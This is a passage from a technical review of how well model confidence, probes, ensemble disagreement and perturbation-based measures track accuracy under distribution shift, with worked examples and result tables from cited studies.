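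Asking a model to state its probabilities seems to lose information that its token probabilities contain. In another of Dixon's experiments, a model classified 200 short market reports into four categories. The category with the highest phrase probability was correct for 88.5% of the reports, compared with 81.5% for the category with the highest stated probability. The 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 13 percentage points.

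*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on damaged pictures. Two models that take both images and text, each with about two billion parameters, identified 100 photographs of food from four options. They saw the photographs first clean and then with six kinds of damage at three severities. One model, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every condition. The other, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of the pilot attempts. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated Qwen2-VL's right and wrong answers.

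| Images | Errors per 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for clean images is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single wrong answer. Ferdous reports an interval of 0.86 to 0.97 around the 0.92, but resampling the same error can't show how other errors would score. The results under glare, low resolution and moderate low light are better evidence, and all three favour token probabilities. For SmolVLM, token probabilities also did better than chance, but less clearly. Ferdous used only one way of asking Qwen2-VL for its confidence, which may partly explain why its stated confidence barely changed.

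Neither kind of confidence tracked accuracy in severe low light. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance for four options, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its token-based confidence by 6. Temperature scaling made calibration worse under these conditions, as it had for image classifiers that were underconfident on clean images. It cut the ECE on clean images from 9 points to almost zero but raised it in severe low light from 65 to 76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model.

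### Do probes work on unfamiliar questions?

Probes did well in the tests by Xia and colleagues, who trained them on 2,000 questions from each of the same four sets. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to see how they perform when the test questions come from a different source than the training questions. This is a bigger shift than rewording, but a probe in use will eventually be applied to such questions.

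They used two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured discrimination with the *prediction-rejection ratio*. This ratio is based on a variant of the risk-coverage curve that tracks the average quality of the answers kept. A ratio of 1 means the uncertainty ranked the answers perfectly, 0 means it ranked them no better than chance, and a negative ratio means worse than chance. The table gives the ratios for Llama on questions with short answers. Token probabilities need no training, so their ratio is the same in every row.

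| The probe's training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

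The middle-layer probe beats token probabilities only on familiar data. On unfamiliar data with short answers, just one of the 11 trained methods in the comparison beat token probabilities. It did so only in the mildest of the four shifts, scoring 0.59 against 0.57. The hidden states still contain information about correctness on the new data, since a probe trained on that data works. But the relationship between hidden states and correctness differs between datasets, so a probe trained on one can predict correctness poorly on another.

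Some design choices make little difference on familiar data but a large one under distribution shift. A probe that averaged the hidden states over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, the averaged one scored 0.25 and the last-token one 0.09. Using only the last token can also make confidence depend on how an answer is worded. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a last-token probe gave "concave lens" 7% confidence and "concave" 100%.

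For long answers, such as summaries, probes were close to chance on unfamiliar data, though how close depends on how the answers are scored. In the mildest shift, the middle-layer probe kept only 9% of its original ratio when an automatic measure of factual consistency scored the answers, and 42% when a language model scored them.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two signals, relying on the probe for questions that resemble its training data and more on token probabilities as questions become less similar. This is much like the correction that Ziomek and colleagues built for images. For Llama's short answers, the combined method scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 on other data. It didn't solve the problem for long answers, because token probabilities were no better than chance for them.

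## Do uncertainty and accuracy move together under perturbation?

The statement that a model's uncertainty rises as its accuracy falls can mean three different things:

- *Tracking*: mean confidence is lower in test conditions where accuracy is lower.
- *Numerical agreement*: mean confidence equals accuracy in every condition, so the calibration gap is always zero.
- *Discrimination*: within a single condition, wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

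A model can score perfectly on tracking and fail on the other two. The hypothetical model below assigns the same confidence to every answer within a condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence of every answer | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Severity 1 | 80% | 85% | +5 points | 0.50 |
| Severity 2 | 70% | 80% | +10 points | 0.50 |
| Severity 3 | 60% | 75% | +15 points | 0.50 |
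| Severity 4 | 50% | 70% | +20 points | 0.50 |

Confidence drops by 5 points whenever accuracy drops by 10, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. Yet overconfidence grows at every step, and the correlation doesn't help someone find the riskiest answers to check by hand. Correlation is a lenient test here because any quantity that falls steadily as severity rises will pass it, including the negative of the severity grade.

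Pooling the conditions can also make discrimination look better than it is. If each condition has the same number of inputs, the AUROC is 0.50 within each of the five conditions but 0.69 when they are pooled, because right answers come more often from the mild conditions, where confidence is higher. Testers should therefore compute AUROC separately at each severity.

A model can also discriminate well without its confidence tracking accuracy. For example, a model might spread its confidences evenly between 60% and 100% in every condition and always give the lowest ones to the predictions most likely to be wrong. It would discriminate well, but its mean confidence would stay at 80% however bad the images got.

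Real models can fail in several of these ways at once. Under severe low light in Ferdous's test, one model's token-based confidence moved in the right direction but by far too little, and it also became much less useful for identifying errors.

### Why calibration would make accuracy predictable

In a perturbation test, the correct labels are known. A hospital that has just bought a new scanner may have thousands of scans and the model's confidence in each one, but no confirmed diagnoses. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy on these scans, the hospital could estimate that accuracy from the mean confidence.

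Calibration would guarantee this. Let $C$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{P}$ be the confidence. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[C] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,P(C = 1 \mid \hat{P})\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{P}].$$

The middle step groups the answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of the groups. The last step replaces each group's accuracy with its confidence, which requires the model to be calibrated on the new scans. Calibration on the old scans only shows that mean confidence matched accuracy on those scans.

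*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) measured the error of this estimate for a dozen ImageNet networks on natural shifts such as sketches, paintings, video frames and newly collected photographs. Assuming that accuracy stayed at its clean level gave an average error of 23 points. Using mean confidence instead reduced the error to 9.2 points, though mean confidence was usually higher than the actual accuracy.

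### Difference of confidences

A simple improvement is to use only the change in confidence. The *difference of confidences* method subtracts the drop in mean confidence from the clean accuracy:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{clean}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

For the overconfident classifier in the opening section, this gives 90 − (92 − 85) = 83%, while the true accuracy was 70%. The 13-point error is exactly the amount by which the calibration gap grew, from +2 to +15. This holds in general, as rearranging the formula shows:

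$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{new}} - \text{gap}_{\text{clean}}$$

So the method can work for a miscalibrated model if its calibration gap stays the same, but the gap usually grows under corruption. For a model that starts out underconfident, the subtraction can even make the estimate worse than using mean confidence alone. The opening section's second model went from 90% accuracy and 80% confidence to 70% accuracy and 73% confidence. The method again predicts 83% accuracy, whereas the model's mean confidence of 73% is nearly right.

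Guillory and colleagues therefore use corrupted photographs with known labels to fit a correction, a straight line that converts a drop in confidence into a drop in accuracy. For the invented model in the table above, the line would have a slope of 2 and would predict every accuracy exactly, even though the model is overconfident. Confidence that tracks accuracy is thus useful even when the two numbers differ, as long as the slope found on known corruptions also applies to the new data.

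Subtraction alone reduced the average error on the natural shifts from 9.2 points to 7.2, and the fitted line reduced it to 5.0. Fréchet distance measures how far the internal representations of new images lie from those of clean ones. It did as well as the difference of confidences on kinds of corruption that the line had not been fitted on, with an error of 3.9 points, but it did worse than plain mean confidence on natural shifts. Testing only on synthetic corruptions would therefore have made Fréchet distance and the difference of confidences look equally good.

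The fitted line also had clear failures:

- On the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the error was 39 points.
- For two kinds of blur, it made the predictions worse than mean confidence alone.
- It helped less with networks trained on heavily altered images, and for one of them it didn't help at all. A slope fitted on synthetic corruptions may be wrong for networks that have learned to withstand them.

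### Average thresholded confidence

A mean can hide what happens among the least confident answers, where most mistakes should be. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count those answers instead. Their method, *average thresholded confidence*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on clean inputs with known answers and note its error rate, say 10%.
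2. Find the confidence threshold that 10% of these inputs fall below, say 62%.
3. Run the model on the new inputs and count how many fall below 62%. If 28% do, the predicted accuracy is 72%.

The number of inputs below the threshold only has to keep matching the number of errors, even if they aren't the same inputs the model gets wrong. But the confidences have to vary. The invented model above has the same confidence in every clean answer, so no threshold can separate 10% of them from the rest. With a threshold of 90%, every answer at severity 1 would fall below it, and the predicted accuracy would be zero.

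The table shows the average error of three methods in percentage points, after temperature scaling on clean data. The difference of confidences is a simple subtraction, without a fitted line. The animal pictures come from a test with 17 broad classes, where "new kinds" are types of animal missing from the training data.

| Test data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
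|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Animals, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

The first two columns are nearly the same because the subtraction corrects only the clean calibration gap, and temperature scaling has already removed most of that gap. Thresholding did better in every row, often by a factor of two or more.

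All three methods did badly on new kinds of animals. This fits the earlier finding that confidence falls less when a picture shows an unfamiliar breed than when corruption lowers accuracy by the same amount. Garg and colleagues fitted a line on familiar kinds and applied it to new ones, which reduced the error of the difference of confidences from 24.4 points to a still large 13.3.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

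Another way to estimate accuracy without labels is to train the same network twice and measure how often the two copies disagree. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that this disagreement rate is close to the error rate of either copy. For networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from different random starting weights, the average error rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%.

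There is no obvious reason why the rate at which two networks disagree should be close to their error rate. Two networks that are each wrong a third of the time could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on different pictures and disagree two thirds of the time.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration. If we train the network many times to classify pictures as cat or dog, we can group the pictures by the share $q$ of the trained copies that predict cat.

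- **Disagreement.** Two randomly chosen copies disagree if one says cat and the other dog, which happens with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
- **Error.** If the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these pictures really are cats. A random copy is wrong about a cat with probability $1-q$ and about a dog with probability $q$, so its error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, the same number.

With $q = 0.8$, both are 32%. Since the equality holds for every value of $q$, it also holds over the whole dataset. The proof extends to more classes, and it covers shifted data if the votes are calibrated on that data. The error here is for a typical single copy, and the combined vote is usually more accurate.

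Suppose perturbation has made the votes overconfident, so that of the pictures that 80% of the copies call cats, only 60% are cats. Two randomly chosen copies still disagree 32% of the time, but a typical copy is now wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. Disagreement therefore underestimates the error when the copies share their mistakes. In an extreme case, the members of BatchEnsemble barely disagreed on corrupted images, although they got about 45% of them wrong.

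Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the argument is circular. They show that disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of calibration. Checking that the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

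Kirsch and Gal also tested whether it is safe to assume calibration. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Because the theorem depends on calibration, it is less reliable when inputs shift or networks disagree, which is when people would most want to use it.

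In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, the actual error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement even though the two values didn't match, so disagreement may still be useful. The calibration theorem doesn't explain this relationship, and Kirsch and Gal leave the question open.

Results on other shifts are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on the other three. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in all 12 combinations except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, disagreement was off by 6.3 points on corrupted ImageNet pictures, somewhat better than mean confidence. On Amazon reviews, disagreement was off by 17.9 points and mean confidence by only 2.4.

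### Do accuracy and calibration get worse together?

A single measurement might be enough if the models that lose the most accuracy under perturbation also lose the most calibration. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 15 pretrained medical image encoders. They trained simple classifiers on the encoders' output for images of skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays, then perturbed the images with blur, compression, noise, low contrast or cropping. They did not test two encoders made for chest X-rays on retinas, which left 43 combinations of encoder and dataset.

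Across these combinations, the correlation between loss of AUROC and loss of calibration was 0.63, so a linear relationship would account for about 40% of the variation in calibration loss. AUROC in this benchmark measures how well a classifier tells diseases apart. The result therefore does not cover discrimination as this report uses the term, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

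The connection is loose in the individual results. Two of the strongest encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still told skin lesions apart well after corruption, but their ECE rose by 11.3 and 9.4 points. On retinal images, the ECE of another encoder, LLaVA-Med, rose by 12.8 points on average and by 41.8 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 3.8 points.

The relationship may be loose partly because ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Loss of accuracy might correlate more strongly with change in the signed calibration gap, but Lin and colleagues don't report that correlation.

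### Accuracy on the line, and where it breaks down

Clean accuracy is another possible predictor of accuracy on shifted data. When researchers plot one against the other for many models, the points often lie close to a line. This pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, is also the baseline for effective robustness. Where it holds, the most accurate model on clean data is also the best choice for shifted data.

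Uncertainty and accuracy stopped moving together in a study of blood cell images. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of 15 encoders to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from one laboratory source, and the test images from three others with different microscopes and preparation. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones.

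On pictures from the original source, every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the source that was hardest to predict, scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70, their rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.27, and the encoder that had been best came tenth. The original scores spanned less than 0.02, which left too little variation to fit a line well. Rankings also changed between other sources. When Sharma and Tapadiva tried all 12 combinations of training and test source, the median rank correlation was 0.45, and the best encoder on the training source lost its lead in eight of them.

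Calibration also broke down, with average ECE rising from 0.4 to 35 points. Temperature scaling fitted on the original source reduced it only to 32, while a temperature fitted with labels from the new source reduced it to 7.

On the hardest source, the models' mean confidence was useless for identifying the best encoder without labels. Its rank correlation with the true scores was 0.04. This is compatible with the results of Guillory and colleagues. Mean confidence may show roughly how much accuracy one model has lost, but it's a poor way to compare models on the same pictures because they differ in how overconfident they are.

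Another statistic seemed to work extremely well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Sharma and Tapadiva averaged each classifier's predicted probabilities over all the pictures and computed the *entropy* of that average, which is highest when all five cell types come out equally common:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \bar{p}_k \ln \bar{p}_k$$

$H(\bar{p})$ detects when a classifier starts to label nearly everything as the same type. It doesn't measure uncertainty about individual cells, because a classifier that is certain about every cell can still have a high $H(\bar{p})$ if it predicts all five types equally often.

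Choosing the encoder with the highest entropy worked because the test set contained equal numbers of each cell type. In real blood, most white blood cells are neutrophils. If neutrophils make up 80% of a sample and the other four types 5% each, a perfect classifier's predictions have an entropy of 0.78. A bad classifier that spreads its predictions evenly over the five types has the maximum entropy, 1.61, so this method would favour the bad one.

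The researchers confirmed this by resampling the pictures. The table shows how much macro-F1 each method for choosing an encoder lost compared with using the best encoder.

| Mix of cells in the test set | Choosing by clean score | Choosing by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Similar to real blood | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.12 | 0.25 |

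An ordinary perturbation test would not reveal this problem, because blurring or recolouring a picture leaves the mix of classes unchanged. Two other methods, which rank encoders by how often they agree with each other, did almost as well as entropy on the balanced set, but Sharma and Tapadiva didn't test them on unbalanced sets.

### What has to stay the same

None of these methods can work for every kind of shift, and an invented example shows why. A simple rule diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs. In the data used to test it, half the patients had flu. Of those with flu, 90% coughed, and of those without, 30% did, so the rule was right 80% of the time. At a new clinic 78% of patients cough, and nobody has tested them for flu yet. There are at least two possible explanations:

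| | Flu has become more common | The clinic attracts people who cough |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often people with and without flu cough | How often people with and without a cough have flu |
| Share of patients with flu | 80% | 61% |
| Accuracy of the rule | 86% | 78% |

The data without diagnoses are identical in both cases, yet the rule becomes more accurate in one and less accurate in the other. The middle column shows a *label shift*, in which the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. The right-hand column shows a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but an input of a given kind is as likely as before to belong to each class.

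If we know which of the two has happened, and the new inputs resemble ones seen before, we can calculate accuracy by reweighting the old results, as in the table. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new data only if our assumptions about the shift determine how the right answers depend on the inputs.

Corruption fits neither description well. Blur changes what each class looks like, which rules out label shift. It also produces images unlike any in the training data, and reweighting has no old results to use for those. Predicting accuracy on corrupted inputs without labels therefore relies on regularities that researchers have observed but can't guarantee:

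| Method | What has to hold on the new data |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | The calibration gap is zero |
| Difference of confidences | The calibration gap is the same as on clean data |
| The same, with a fitted line | Accuracy falls with confidence at the same rate as in the data used for fitting |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of answers below the threshold equals the error rate |
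| Disagreement | The votes of separately trained copies are calibrated, at least on average |

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, studies three tasks on new unlabelled data: calibrating a classifier, estimating how common each class is, and predicting the classifier's accuracy. He proves that, for classifiers with two classes, a perfect method for any one of these tasks would also solve the other two.

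A method that could predict accuracy under any shift would also solve calibration under any shift. Suppose a spam filter flags 300 of 1,000 emails, and the method correctly predicts that the filter is 90% accurate on the flagged emails and 95% accurate on the rest. Then 270 of the flagged emails and 35 of the other 700 are spam, for a total of 305. Repeating this calculation for each group of emails with the same filter score gives the share of spam at every score, and those shares are calibrated probabilities.

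In Moreo's experiments, the best calibration method depended on the type of shift. To approximate covariate shift, he trained classifiers on one collection of film or business reviews and applied them to another. None of four specialised calibration methods beat Platt scaling, an older method that fits a curve from scores to probabilities on the original data. A method that Moreo built from the difference of confidences was among the best. When he changed the class proportions instead, all four specialised methods clearly beat Platt scaling, and one designed for label shift did best of the four by a wide margin.

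Checking a few labels can give a better estimate of a model's accuracy than a more sophisticated method. If a model is 70% accurate, checking 100 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate that is off by about 4 points on average, whatever the shift. Average thresholded confidence was off by an average of 2.5 points on corrupted ImageNet pictures, about as accurate as checking 200 answers. On new kinds of animals, its error was 14.5 points, which is less accurate than checking ten.

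## Can a model's reaction to perturbation serve as its uncertainty estimate?

Many commercial models return an answer without a probability. Users can still give such a model several altered copies of one input and count how often the answer changes. If it changes often, the model was probably close to choosing a different answer, and users hope that such predictions are also the most likely to be wrong.

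The general procedure is as follows:

1. Choose what to perturb: the input, the model's weights, or its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers).
2. Run the model many times on the same input, with a new random perturbation each time.
3. Collect the answers and measure their spread, using entropy for classes and variance for numbers.

Perturbing the input in this way is called *test-time augmentation*. It requires no access to the model's internals, unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which perturbs the network itself. For language models, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that rewords the prompt and varies how randomly the model picks its words.

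Suppose a classifier sees 20 noisy copies of a photograph and labels 14 of them "cat" and 6 "dog". The vote share for cat is 70%, and the entropy of the votes is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61.$$

Entropy is 0 when all the copies get the same answer and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when there are two answers. With 20 copies, the vote share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so another 20 copies could easily give 12 or 16 votes for cat.

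### Why a 70% vote is not a 70% chance of being right

The vote share depends on how much noise the tester adds. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, analyse this for two classes. Let $m$ be the lead of cat over dog in raw score, which gives a softmax confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. If the noise shifts this lead by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$, the model still answers "cat" with probability

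$$p_A = \Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A photograph with a lead of 2 has a confidence of 88%, but its vote share could be almost anything above one half:

| Noise in the lead, $s$ | Vote share for cat |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 20 | 54% |

Solving for the confidence gives

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}},$$

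where $a$ takes the place of the unknown $s$. A vote share of 70% becomes a confidence of 63% if $a = 1$ and 89% if $a = 4$. Pitas and Arbel choose $a$ using images with known labels.

They identify two sources of error. The same input noise can move the lead by different amounts for different images, so no single $a$ suits them all. The shifts may also not follow a normal distribution. Even without these errors, the formula only recovers the model's own softmax confidence, which may be badly calibrated. Fitting $a$ to labelled images can partly correct the calibration, with the same limits as temperature scaling.

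The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-100, with ten altered copies per image and ECE in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, always 100% confidence | 75.9% | 24.1 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.4% | 16.5 | 0.71 |
| Random rotations | 73.1% | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian noise, with a curve learned on CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.0 | 0.54 |

The first row is an easy baseline to beat. The advantage of rotations over Gaussian noise is more informative, and Pitas and Arbel attribute it to the two errors, which were larger for Gaussian noise. For the last row, they replaced the normal curve with one learned on another dataset and tuned the noise again. That row has the best ECE, but its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was almost the same as with a single query, so the noise was probably too weak to change many answers.

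### How much perturbation is tolerable?

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, studied models that predict a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. Let $Z$ be the prediction under a random perturbation, $Y$ the true value, and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z] - Y|$ the error of the average perturbed prediction. Then for any margin $t > C$,

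$$P(|Z - Y| \geq t) \leq \frac{\text{Var}(Z)}{(t - C)^2}.$$

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean. Suppose the perturbed distances have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and their average is off by $C$ = 0.1 m. The chance of an error of at least 0.5 m is at most 0.1²/(0.5 − 0.1)², or about 6%. If a stronger perturbation raises the standard deviation to 0.2 m and $C$ to 0.3 m, the bound rises to 100%, which is useless. Mi and colleagues therefore recommend *tolerable* perturbations, which keep $C$ small. For example, they didn't rotate pictures by 90 degrees for the distance model, because its predictions depend on which way is up.

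In practice $C$ is unknown, so the uncertainty estimate is the variance alone. The variance misses any error that the model makes consistently. For example, if every perturbed prediction is 2 m too long, the variance is zero.

Language models make such errors too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every resample, and it uses 15 resamples per question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared otherwise identical models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Both studies resampled answers to unperturbed questions. Rewording the questions might expose some of these errors.

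Whether a perturbation is tolerable also depends on the model. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions over 50 copies of each medical image, altered with ordinary flips, slight rotations, crops and colour changes. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 87% to 55%. One network's ECE rose from 1.1 to 13.6 points, although another's fell from 19.6 to 3.9. Using more copies recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the perturbations were causing systematic errors that averaging couldn't remove. The study was small, the networks had trained on unaltered images, and the images were only 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation changed many pixels.

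A simple way to choose the noise level is to increase it until accuracy starts to fall. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to the hidden states of language models. Accuracy changed little under weak noise, then fell steeply to nearly random guessing as the noise increased. The chosen level kept accuracy within 2–5% of its original value.

### Choosing the level at which entropy tracks accuracy

Al Shaar, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *ClaudesLens*, a bachelor's thesis, propose choosing the noise level by how well entropy tracks accuracy. They define two indices for noise of strength $\sigma$:

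$$\text{PI} = \alpha - \alpha_\sigma, \qquad \text{PSI} = \alpha_\sigma - \lambda \, \text{corr}(\beta_\sigma, H_\sigma).$$

The *perturbation index* (PI) is the drop from clean accuracy $\alpha$ to accuracy $\alpha_\sigma$ under noise. In the *perturbation stability index* (PSI), $\beta_\sigma$ is 1 if a noisy prediction is right and 0 if wrong, and $H_\sigma$ is the entropy of the answers to that image. The PSI subtracts the correlation between $\beta_\sigma$ and $H_\sigma$, weighted by $\lambda$. This correlation should be negative, so subtracting it raises the index.

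The students tested three models on handwritten digits, with ten noisy runs per image. For a Vision Transformer with noise added to the image, their published scores imply these values:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy under noise | Correlation of entropy with being right | PSI, $\lambda = 0.1$ | PSI, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | −0.32 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 47% | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
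| 1 | 16% | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As expected, entropy tracked accuracy best at an intermediate noise level. But the level with the highest PSI depends on $\lambda$, and the thesis gives no rule for setting $\lambda$. The two approaches to choosing noise also conflict here. The network's clean accuracy was 95%, so even the weakest noise in the table is far from tolerable.

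At the highest noise level, the Vision Transformer gave nearly every image the same label. The entropy of its predictions was therefore close to zero, so it looked certain about images that were almost pure static. Low entropy is reassuring only if the perturbed images are still recognisable.

Adding noise to the weights worked worse. Even the weakest noise reduced both large networks to about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten digits. The thesis tested only one easy dataset, with four noise levels and ten runs per image, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that the index works in general.

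### Does combining perturbed predictions improve calibration?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't retrain it, but it can perturb the scans it gives the model. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (Le, Paschali and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on models trained to stand in for commercial ones. Each CT scan was altered in 18 ways, using six kinds of change, such as rotation and motion blur, at three severities. The best method learns a weight for each alteration from about 2,000 labelled scans, then blends the weighted average of the predictions on the altered copies with the original prediction. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

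| | Clot in the lung | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 23.9 | 5.1 |
| Plain average over all copies | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Highest probability from any copy | 33.6 | 22.9 |
| Learned weights, blended with the original | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 24.2 | 3.2 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 22.4 | 3.1 |

For lung clots, the learned weights improved the Brier score from 0.231 to 0.185. That is still slightly worse than a constant forecast of 24%, which would score 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182 because about 24% of the patients had a clot. For bleeding, the learned weights were only 0.3 points better than temperature scaling, well within the variation between training runs. Combining the copies also didn't consistently improve how well the models separated sick patients from healthy ones.

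### Robustness quantification and uncertainty quantification

An alternative is to measure how large a perturbation a prediction can withstand. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this to classifiers that learn a joint probability $P(c, f)$ for every class $c$ and set of features $f$. They perturb the learned distribution instead of the input. *Robustness quantification* measures how wrong that distribution could be before the prediction might change, whereas uncertainty quantification estimates how much uncertainty there is.

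Their *global* measure mixes the learned distribution with a share $\varepsilon$ of any other distribution and finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ that can overturn the prediction:

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{1 + \Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in joint probability between the two most likely classes. Suppose a common set of symptoms occurs together with flu in 8% of patients and with a cold in 2%. The model is 80% confident in flu, $\Delta$ is 0.06, and $r$ is about 0.057. For a set of symptoms a hundred times rarer, with 0.08% and 0.02%, confidence is still 80% but $r$ is only about 0.0006. The measure therefore gives less credit to predictions about unusual patients, for whom the model has less data. A *local* measure perturbs each of the model's parameters separately and has to be found by a numerical search.

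Detavernier and De Bock compared both measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets, including credit records and medical data. Each measure ranked the predictions by reliability. They scored each ranking by the area under a risk-coverage curve that plots accuracy instead of risk, so a larger area is better.

They tested naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to decision trees. In a harder test, naive Bayes learned from only 50 cases, with each feature value replaced by a wrong one 20% of the time. The last column compares local robustness with one strong alternative, the entropy of the average prediction of ten models trained on resampled data.

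| | Datasets where local robustness beat all other measures | Local robustness against ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard data | 6 of 14 | 6 wins, 7 losses, 1 tie |
| Generative forests, standard data | 7 of 14 | 8 wins, 6 losses |
| Naive Bayes, scarce and shifted data | 9 of 14 | 10 wins, 4 losses |

On standard data the two were about equal, but robustness had a clear advantage when data were scarce and shifted. This fits the rationale for using robustness, which is that uncertainty is hard to estimate from a poor sample. Global robustness did much worse and was best on only one dataset, in the harder test. It had done better in *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025), where it was the best measure on artificial data that were both scarce and shifted.

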